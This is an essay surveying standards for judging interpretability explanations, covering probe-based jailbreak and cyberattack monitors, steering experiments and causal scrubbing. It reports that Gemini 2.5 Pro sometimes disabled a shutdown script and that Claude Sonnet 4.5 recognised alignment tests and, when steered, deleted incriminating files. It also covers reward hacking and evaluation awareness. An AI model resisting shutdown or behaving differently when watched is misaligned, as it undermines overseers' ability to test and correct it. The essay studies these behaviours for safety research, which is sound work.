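Probes add little computation because they read activations the model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that linear probes detect jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra compute. This makes probes a natural first stage in a cascade, where a model that uses more compute examines only the cases the probe can't settle. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed such cascades. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation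 and a human response.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed error rates for probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They drew their ordinary training prompts from one Google product and their test prompts from another, and trained the probes in the table below on short prompts only. The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the probe they selected for further study and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to classify the prompt.

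| Test environment | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding prompts, very long | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn cybersecurity conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
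| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts containing an attack | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as narratives | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe does acceptably on short attacks but misses nearly all the long ones, because it averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens and a few suspicious ones hardly change the result. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. Both probes read the same model's activations, so the linear probe's failure doesn't mean the activations lacked the information. Taking the maximum can also produce false positives, and one variant that caught every long attack also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

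If we tolerate a miss rate of 10%, the selected probe passes on short attacks, long attacks and known jailbreaks. It fails on multi-turn attacks and on attacks disguised as narratives, so it would be too strong to say that it detects cyberattacks. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash brought the overall error below that of the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but the rates in the table are for the research versions.

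Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters and scores every token as Beam processes it. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On the main test set it then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, against 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. With the same threshold, the false-positive rate varied greatly between environments:

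- 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions
- 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations
- 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment
- 19.3% of harmless conversations from the security company Gray Swan, with a standard error of 8.6 points

With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the system's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it ran on its own processor. Alfano and colleagues also varied the style of request, the tools and the model that generated the conversations, and most of these changes made little difference. They don't report any test that varied the language.

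A probe's environment also includes the model, which developers often update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests probes that are left unchanged when the model is updated. Benign updates changed the false-positive rate at the old threshold but had little effect on how well the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. For example, an update that raises every score by the same amount preserves the ranking but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. Checking only the ranking misses most of the damaging updates, while estimating the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts catches most of them.

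### Monitoring a behaviour that nobody can localize

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a behaviour that a monitor could detect although patching didn't reveal its source. They gave 398 multiple-choice questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They asked each question with and without a statement that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. In 48 cases the model answered correctly without the statement and switched to the endorsed wrong option with it.

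The monitor was another language model, GPT-5.4, which received the question, the chain of thought, the final answer and the correct answer. It correctly classified all 22 test cases, 11 in which the model had switched and 11 in which it had kept the right answer.

To look for the cause inside the model, Li and colleagues copied activations from the run without the expert into the run with the expert. They measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct answer came back:

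$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}},$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the expert's answer. If the expert's endorsement lowers $m$ from 4 to −2 and a patch raises it to 1, then $R$ is 3/6, or 0.5. (They clipped $R$ to lie between 0 and 1.) A site responsible for the switch should give a higher $R$ in cases where the model switched than in controls where it didn't.

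Li and colleagues ran seven tests of this kind. The first compared switched cases with matched controls. The next two checked whether the result depended on where the answer appeared or on reading it after the reasoning. The fourth chose candidate layers using other cases. The fifth scanned six layers at the last 24 token positions, and it was the only test to find a larger effect in the switched cases. But a search of 144 combinations of layer and position will usually turn up something by chance. The last two tests patched the most promising sites together and tried selected sites on held-out cases, and in both the effect was smaller in the switched cases.

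They conclude that the behaviour is "monitorable but not compactly localized under the tested methods". The cause may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it. They don't conclude that no compact mechanism exists, or that the chain of thought misrepresents the computation. Negative differences are hard to interpret here because the denominator of $R$ varies in size and sign between cases.

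The study shows that successful monitoring is not evidence that the mechanism is known, but it only weakly supports the correlate standard. The monitor read text rather than activations, and it had access to the correct answers. A rule that checks only whether the final answer is correct also gets all 22 cases right. Li and colleagues selected the cases using an earlier round of patching, so the sample wasn't random. A more useful test would be to predict from the activations, before the model answers, whether it will defer to the expert.

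The same paper suggests also comparing probes with a classifier that reads the model's text. In a separate study of security analysis, probes could detect from the activations whether the model's reasoning contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability, but a simple classifier reading the same reasoning did about as well. If the text already contains the answer, a probe is worth using only if it is cheaper or faster to run.

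### Cues that stop accompanying the behaviour

The main objection to the correlate standard is that a probe may have learned a cue that accompanies the behaviour now but may not later. A barometer also falls when someone carries it up a mountain, whatever the weather. A probe for cyberattacks might respond to security vocabulary, and start flagging harmless requests once many of the model's users are security engineers.

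Defenders can reply that this is testable. Once someone names the suspected cue, researchers can collect inputs that have the cue without the behaviour, and others that have the behaviour without the cue, and measure the predictor's error on them. Kramár and colleagues ran a test of this kind with harmless cybersecurity questions. Their selected probe flags the short ones almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, which suggests that it responds to the subject as well as the intent.

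Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses a different check for spurious correlations. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by cheating, and Goodfire found a direction for it using simple synthetic code examples. The researchers then looked for the internet texts that activated the direction most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information. Neither is a programming exercise, so the direction isn't just tracking the format of the original examples. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the probe would wrongly flag honest work.

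The reply works only for cues that someone has thought of and environments that someone can sample. An advocate of the mediation standard would say that knowing the cause helps with the rest, but experiments would have to show whether causal features predict better on new inputs. Training a model against a monitor can also break the correlation that the monitor relies on. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so developers can't assume that what worked on one model will work on its successor. They have to keep measuring, and the easiest measurement, which is to run the probe on a trusted set of harmless prompts, covers only half of the definition. It can reveal a rise in false alarms, but developers need fresh examples of the behaviour to find out what the probe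 has started to miss.

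## The view that an explanation should tell us what to change

A probe can detect that a model is about to refuse a harmless request, but a developer still has to work out how to prevent the refusal. That requires an intervention recipe, which specifies what to change inside the model, where and by how much, to get a stated change in behaviour. For example, a recipe might be "subtract twice this vector at layer 15 on every token, and the model will refuse fewer harmless requests". Under the recipe standard, an explanation is good to the extent that it leads to working recipes or to other decisions that turn out well.

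The main argument for the standard is that researchers can easily fool themselves about how much they understand. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives an example from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE reproduced activations while using only a few features. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a lower error would let anyone do. The team thinks it learned far more from tasks with a clear result, such as testing whether probes built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data. It had predicted that they would, but this mostly turned out to be false.

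A recipe can fail in the same informative way. In the four-unit network, the refusals continue after someone switches A off, so "A produces the refusals" is a worse explanation than it sounds.

People who hold this view draw different conclusions when a recipe works. Orgad and colleagues take success as evidence that the research is useful, and Google DeepMind treats it as a check that a finding is real and matters. Bhalla and colleagues use it to measure whether the explanation is correct, which is a much stronger claim because research can be useful without being right about the model.

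### Decisions as well as edits

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its findings guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that someone wouldn't have made without the finding. Examples include an engineer editing a model's weights, a doctor overruling a diagnosis because the model relied on an irrelevant part of the scan, and a company passing a question to a more expensive model because the cheap one's activations suggest it will get the answer wrong.

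On this broad reading, even unit C meets the standard when the decision is whether to block a reply. It fails only if the explanation must identify what to change inside the model. The broad reading therefore overlaps with the correlate standard, and the two standards differ only on the narrow reading.

Orgad and colleagues grade research on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with implementation details. Validation is how well experiments support the action, from an untested suggestion to systematic evidence of results that matter outside the field. For example, in 2021 researchers proposed that MLP blocks work like a memory, in which the first matrix recognises a pattern in the text and the second retrieves the information associated with it. They recommended no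 specific action, so the proposal scores low on both scales, but it led to methods for editing facts in a model's weights, which score high on both.

Orgad and colleagues' exemption for exploratory work covers cases like this. They say they don't disagree with the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. The exemption is sensible, but it means that nobody in 2021 could have used this standard to decide whether the memory proposal was a good explanation.

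They also keep accuracy as a separate requirement. Researchers who claim to have found the part of a model that compares two items when it sorts a list should be able to intervene there and reliably swap two specific items in the output, while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Someone who holds the mediation standard could accept all of this.

### Intervention as a measure of correctness

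Bhalla and colleagues call intervention "a fundamental goal of interpretability". Different methods describe activations in different vocabularies, which makes them hard to compare, so they treat each method as a dictionary $D$ that translates an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$. The experimenter edits the list and translates it back:

$$z = \sigma(xD), \qquad z' = \mathrm{Edit}(z), \qquad \hat{x}' = z'D^{-1}.$$

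In an SAE, $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, and in some other methods it does nothing. The model then continues running from $\hat{x}'$ instead of $x$.

An SAE's dictionary is the set of features it has learned. The logit lens takes its dictionary from the matrix the model uses to score tokens after its last layer, so each feature corresponds to a word or piece of a word. The tuned lens adds a learned correction to the logit lens. Neither lens has an exact inverse, so Bhalla and colleagues use an approximate one.

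To raise a feature, they set its strength to $\alpha$ times the largest strength in the list. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), where the first number is for snow and the second is for coffee. With $\alpha = 1.5$, raising coffee changes its entry to $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, so the edited activation is (2, 3). The same $\alpha$ can produce a small edit with one method and a large one with another, so they compare methods by the relative size of the edit, $\lVert \hat{x}' - x \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, which here is $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89. For probes and steering vectors, they add a multiple of the vector to $x$.

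The main experiments used ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite dad joke. The intervention success rate measures how often the output mentions the topic after the edit. A model can score highly by repeating one word, and a strong logit-lens edit for yoga produced a song called "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga". The second metric therefore compares success with coherence, which another language model rated for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated well with human ratings.

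Among the interpretability methods, the two lenses did best on these simple topics, succeeding about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping coherence close to the unedited model's. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to succeed reasonably often. But simply asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods. Prompting also generally did better on three harder targets: religious language, gendered language and answering in French.

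Some of the failures support Bhalla and colleagues' view that intervention tests explanations. They found by intervening that the label "references to coffee" was wrong for one SAE feature. Raising the feature doesn't always produce references to coffee, because it sometimes represents beans or coffee beans.

The lenses' success is harder to interpret. A logit-lens direction comes from the matrix that turns activations into words, so pushing along it should make the word more likely whether or not the model normally represents the concept that way. Bhalla and colleagues found that the lenses and the SAEs edited activations in nearly perpendicular directions, even on topics where both succeeded. Both directions can make a model mention coffee, but at most one can be the direction in which it represents coffee. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAE features may be more closely tied to the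 text the model has read, and the lenses to the word it is about to write. If so, the success rate measures control over the output better than it measures whether a label is correct.

### Proxy tasks and the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind recommends that researchers first choose a "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. It then recommends choosing a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards the North Star. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it.

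The team also advises trying the simplest methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They found an explanation and a working fix without examining the model's activations.

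Their leading example does involve activations. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios where it could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model did nothing misaligned in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers wanted to know how it would act if it didn't recognize the test.

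They assembled 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". Subtracting any of the 14 while the model ran made it mention testing less often. With the most effective vectors, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 0% to 8 or 9%. With most of the others, it rose to between 1 and 5% or stayed at 0%.

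Google DeepMind concludes that Anthropic's alignment tests had stopped working and that interpretability researchers fixed them with a simple vector and a very incomplete understanding of the model. But it also raises the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 would never misbehave, and that the vector contained some concept related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

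Anthropic describes the same problem. The vector would encode more than one thing, like the sentiment direction that also encodes topic, so subtracting it could cause misbehaviour even if the model's awareness of tests never affected its behaviour.

Several findings make this less likely, though Anthropic doesn't rule it out. Ten random SAE features, subtracted at the same strength as the selected ones, produced no misaligned actions, so the increase isn't just an effect of disturbing the model. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. In a separate set of scenarios about financial crime, the same method left misaligned actions at 0, which we wouldn't expect if the vectors simply removed the model's tendency to avoid wrongdoing. This last result is weak evidence, because those scenarios may have been less likely to elicit misaligned actions in the first place.

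Other findings are less reassuring. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when these models misbehave without steering. Anthropic thinks the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In an earlier version of the model, run without steering, four of the SAE features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

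The effect is probably partly real, but 8% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside a test. It is close to the highest of 14 results, and the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbling the output. Google DeepMind writes that the tests "weren't measuring alignment", which goes further than Anthropic's conclusion that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the earlier Sonnet 4 (about 11% of the scenarios). Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests, which is good advice even if the 8% is too high.

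Jack Lindsey, whose team did the steering, recommends choosing vectors by how well they suppress awareness of testing, never by how much misbehaviour they produce. Someone who searches for the vector that produces the most misbehaviour will find one, whatever the model was like before. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation, which is another way to separate the effects. Researchers then know what the behaviour should look like once the model is no longer aware of being tested, and can check whether steering reproduces it.

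The problem has continued in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had no obvious alternative to steering. Where alternatives exist, steering has usually done worse. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making two of Google's Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. It took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, which should have given SAEs an advantage.

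A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or 0 if any of the ratings is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. A perfect answer that ignores the concept scores 0, as does a string of nonsense about the concept.

| Method | What it does | Mean score |
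|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts instructions written by another model before the request | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | Retrains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Adds the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
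| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that the probe uses to detect the concept | 0.098 |

Prompting's score also rose with the larger model, from about 0.7 to about 1.07, while the SAE score hardly changed. Linear probes came nearly last, although they were among the best methods for detecting the same concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels caused much of the SAEs' low score. They relabelled SAE features with the tags people had put on posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, choosing the features that best matched the tags. With these labels, SAEs came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several subjects, though they still trailed prompting. The comparison isn't exact, because the tags were simpler concepts than the original labels, and prompting improved with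 them too. But the result shows that a recipe can fail because a feature that steers well has a bad label.

Steering works better on some behaviours than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they made a steering vector in the usual way, from prompts that encouraged the behaviour and prompts that discouraged it, and added the vector at layer 15. As a baseline, they used a prompt that told the model who or what to be. Another model scored how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

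| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak interpret their results to mean that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge. A vector can make the model sound more like Marie Curie without making it recall her biography. If they are right, their explanation is a reason to use steering for dispositions and prompts for anything that depends on facts. But they tried only one layer of one fairly small model, and other layers might work better for public figures.

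Steering's lead on personality traits looks less impressive once we include its side effects. Across all the behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, against about 80 and 88 for prompting. If steering did the average amount of damage on personality traits, a harmonic mean like AxBench's would give it about 55 and prompting about 85. Bas and Novak also found that the distance between the two sets of activations used to make a vector barely correlated with how well the vector steered (−0.045), so a developer has to test each recipe to see whether it works.

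### What a recipe has to beat

Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", in which researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. They want these methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning too, and they measure a finding's value by how much it adds to what simpler methods can do. *AxBench* is fairly unusual in making this comparison. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), most studies compare steering with other kinds of steering or with prompting, and few include fine-tuning.

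This comparison is right for a developer choosing a method, but it isn't a fair test of an explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, so prompting is a very hard baseline to match. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product but still informative in research. If raising a coffee feature makes a model write about coffee 60% of the time, and asking it to write about coffee works 95% of the time, the developer should just ask, but the feature's label may still be right.

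The recipe supports the explanation only if it works better than what people could have done without the explanation. If the explanation is that a particular feature represents coffee, researchers should compare editing that feature with equally strong edits to other features, as Anthropic did with random SAE features. If the explanation is that one layer matters more than the others, they should make the same edit at other layers. The edit should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, because an edit that changes everything supports no particular explanation.

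By this measure, a successful steering vector often does little to support any explanation. A researcher can compute a difference of averages from examples with and without the behaviour, and needs no theory of how the model produces it. Google DeepMind makes this point about the Sonnet 4.5 work, which it describes as using model internals for control and not for understanding. The interpretability tools contributed more at an earlier stage, when Anthropic used an SAE to compare versions of the model and found that features for fake and fictional content had become much more active on the alignment tests over the course of training. That gave the researchers reason to suspect that the model was recognising the tests internally.

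Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, show how easily people can fix a model without understanding it. They asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to correct mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images to text. In one task, words written on an image misled the model, and in the other, it gave women lower-status job titles than men. The participants saw which SAE features contributed most to each answer and could turn them up or down. All eight corrected both kinds of mistake, sometimes without identifying what was going wrong or which feature was responsible. Some worried that fixing the answer for one image would have effects elsewhere, a reasonable concern when nobody knows why the fix worked.

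*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) gives a better example of an explanation that contributes to a recipe. It treats a prompt as a kind of steering, studies how the prompt changes the activations, and finds that the usual steering methods imitate these changes poorly. The researchers built a method that estimates a separate steering strength for each token from the model's activations. It outperformed existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench, though prompting stayed ahead on a test with more complex instructions. The researchers used their account of how prompts work to decide what to change about steering, and they could compare the result with steering that ignored that account.

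### Choosing and defining the task

All of this depends on choosing a good task. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, and Google DeepMind accepts that this applies to proxy tasks. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss real strategic deception.

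The team's answer is to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without serving the real goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it stops measuring progress toward that goal. Bhalla and colleagues' coherence score is one such repair, since success rates alone would reward a model that only says "yoga". Repairs can introduce new errors. When Jørgensen and Hansen read AxBench's ratings, they found answers on the right topic that the judge had scored 0 on whether they included the concept. These problems are a reason to use several measures and read the outputs, but not to return to reconstruction error, which researchers can also optimise without learning anything useful.

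Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, has a different complaint about both Google DeepMind and Orgad and colleagues. They tell researchers to choose concrete tasks without defining what a concrete task is. Hullman proposes specifying

- the state $s$, the unknown fact that matters;
- the possible actions $a$;
- the signal $v$, everything the person can see;
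- the scoring rule $u(a, s)$;
- how signals and states really go together.

The most that the signal can be worth is the gap between an ideal decision-maker who sees it and one who knows only how common each state is:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid v\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big].$$

Hullman's example is an auditor who has to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. Suppose half of all models were trained on such comments, and an SAE feature for insults is active in 80% of those models and 20% of the others. Without the feature, the auditor can only guess and is right 50% of the time. An ideal auditor flags a model whenever the feature is active, and is right 80% of the time. If real auditors reach 65%, they get half of the available benefit.

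Now suppose that only 5% of models had toxic data. An auditor who never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Even an ideal auditor can't use the explanation to improve on this, because the data was toxic in only 17% of models with the active feature. But if missing a toxic model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, flagging the models with the active feature reduces the average harm per model from the equivalent of 0.5 false alarms to 0.29. A researcher who reported only accuracy would have concluded that the explanation was useless.

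This improves on telling researchers to pick a concrete task. Hullman also claims that changing the explanation method can't raise the ceiling, because an explanation is computed from information that an ideal decision-maker already has. That holds only if the auditor can see everything that goes into the explanation. Two models can give the same answer to the same prompt while their activations differ, so an auditor who sees only text can learn something new from an SAE feature. Even when the ceiling is fixed, explanations can still help real auditors, who are far from ideal.

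Decision theory makes a task precise but leaves open what "interpretable" means. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, consider the whole field ill-posed until it has a definition that people can test and use to design models. They propose four conditions:

- The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- The model keeps only the information that its task requires.
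- Its concepts mean the same as the user's.
- It has a form that the user can reason about, such as a linear formula for someone who thinks in linear terms.

Their condition about prediction is that translating an input into human terms and letting the user predict the answer must give the same result as running the model and translating its answer. Checking this for every possible input is infeasible for all but tiny models, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values. The requirement to discard irrelevant information is meant to make the check manageable.

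A definition like this could help someone design a model that people can understand from the start. It is less help to a developer whose existing language model refuses too many requests. The developer can measure refusals before and after an edit, check what else changed and compare the edit with a prompt without a general definition of interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues also use "actionable" differently from Orgad and colleagues. They call a definition actionable if researchers can test it and build on it, and a model could satisfy all four of their conditions without anyone knowing which change would improve it.

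## The view that an explanation should give the whole mechanism

A fix that works on today's model may fail on the next one, and a developer who doesn't know why it worked can't predict the failure. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes this argument for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to fixing broken software by switching configuration options until the fault disappears. Someone who understands the fault knows which later changes could bring it back. Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to future AI systems, which will probably differ a lot from current ones.

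Gao also argues that understanding helps when different hypotheses predict the same behaviour. A model that shares its developers' goals and a model that only pretends to may give identical answers in every test. Programmers who print a few values each time they run a program learn a little each time, but with a debugger, which lets them inspect the program as it runs, they may discover several wrong assumptions at once.

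Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that the strictest metrics researchers have devised give every existing method a score of exactly zero. Gao sees this as room for progress, since researchers can work with weaker metrics and keep making them stricter. But researchers can't use a metric that gives everything zero to tell good explanations from bad ones, so for now they have to rely on the weaker metrics. They also have little incentive to adopt stricter ones, which make their results look worse than earlier results.

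### Causal scrubbing

Gao wants researchers to test circuits with causal scrubbing or a successor to it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method in 2022. If an explanation is right, many of the model's activations should be interchangeable, so the experimenter swaps all of them at once and checks whether the model still performs well.

Suppose a model takes three numbers and answers yes or no. The hypothesis is that component P checks whether the first number is above 3, Q checks whether the second is, and R answers yes if either check succeeds. The third number and a further component, S, play no part. The test works backwards from the output:

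1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7). R should answer yes.
2. Pick another input on which R should also answer yes, such as (8, 0, 4). R's activation on this input should do just as well.
3. Build that activation from further swaps. On (8, 0, 4), P's check succeeds and Q's fails. Take P's activation from any input whose first number is above 3, and Q's from any input whose second number isn't.
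4. Wherever the hypothesis treats something as irrelevant, use its value from a random input. This applies to S, and to the second and third numbers when computing P.
5. Run the rest of the model, record the loss, and repeat for many starting inputs.

Redwood Research reports the result as the share of performance recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

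where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than setting the other parts to zero. In the four-unit network, A alone reproduces the refusals when everything else is zero. But if the hypothesis is that only A matters, causal scrubbing gives B its value from a random request. If half of all requests are harmful, B will be 1 on half of the harmless ones, and the network will wrongly refuse them. The hypothesis that both A and B carry z would pass the test. Redwood Research prefers random values because "this part doesn't matter" usually means that the part carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the model would work without it.

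Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers thought that two attention heads checked whether the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, and that a third head checked the nesting. When they added an account of how the first two heads got their information, they recovered 88% of performance. With an account of the third head instead, they recovered 84%, and with both, 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

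They also tested the usual account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. A simple version of this account recovered only 35%. A version that allowed information to flow through several more routes recovered 86%.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later commented that the team didn't know whether scores like 72% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. These results contributed to Redwood Research's decision to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks that faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models are infeasible, and that researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks. These doubts challenge Gao's programme, although another commenter found that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up well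 under the test.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong explanation, because it can't distinguish detectors of two concepts that always occur together in the data.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can train a model that is easier to explain than an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

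The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when everything outside it was fixed at its average over the training data. That loss is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were both necessary and sufficient by these tests.

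The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One channel detects the opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head uses the first channel to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. A well-known circuit from 2022, for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, contained more than two dozen whole attention heads and left the MLPs unexplained. But that circuit came from an existing model, where finding a circuit is harder.

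A more impressive result concerns how the model closes a list, which takes two brackets if the list is nested and one if it is flat. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so if the explanation is right, the model should mistake a very long nested list for a flat one. The full, intact network does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than an ablation score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a mistake on a kind of input they hadn't used to find the circuit.

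The circuits still don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Swapping activations that should be equivalent preserves performance on only some tasks, and replacing irrelevant activations with random ones is a much harder test than replacing them with averages. The three circuits the team interpreted by hand also looked simple from the start, and each took about a day to interpret.

Scale is a bigger problem, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to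 output the wrong mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### What makes one explanation better than another

Tests of necessity and sufficiency help to decide which parts belong in an explanation, but they leave open what else a good explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to be

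- model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it;
- ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network;
- causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable, which means that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

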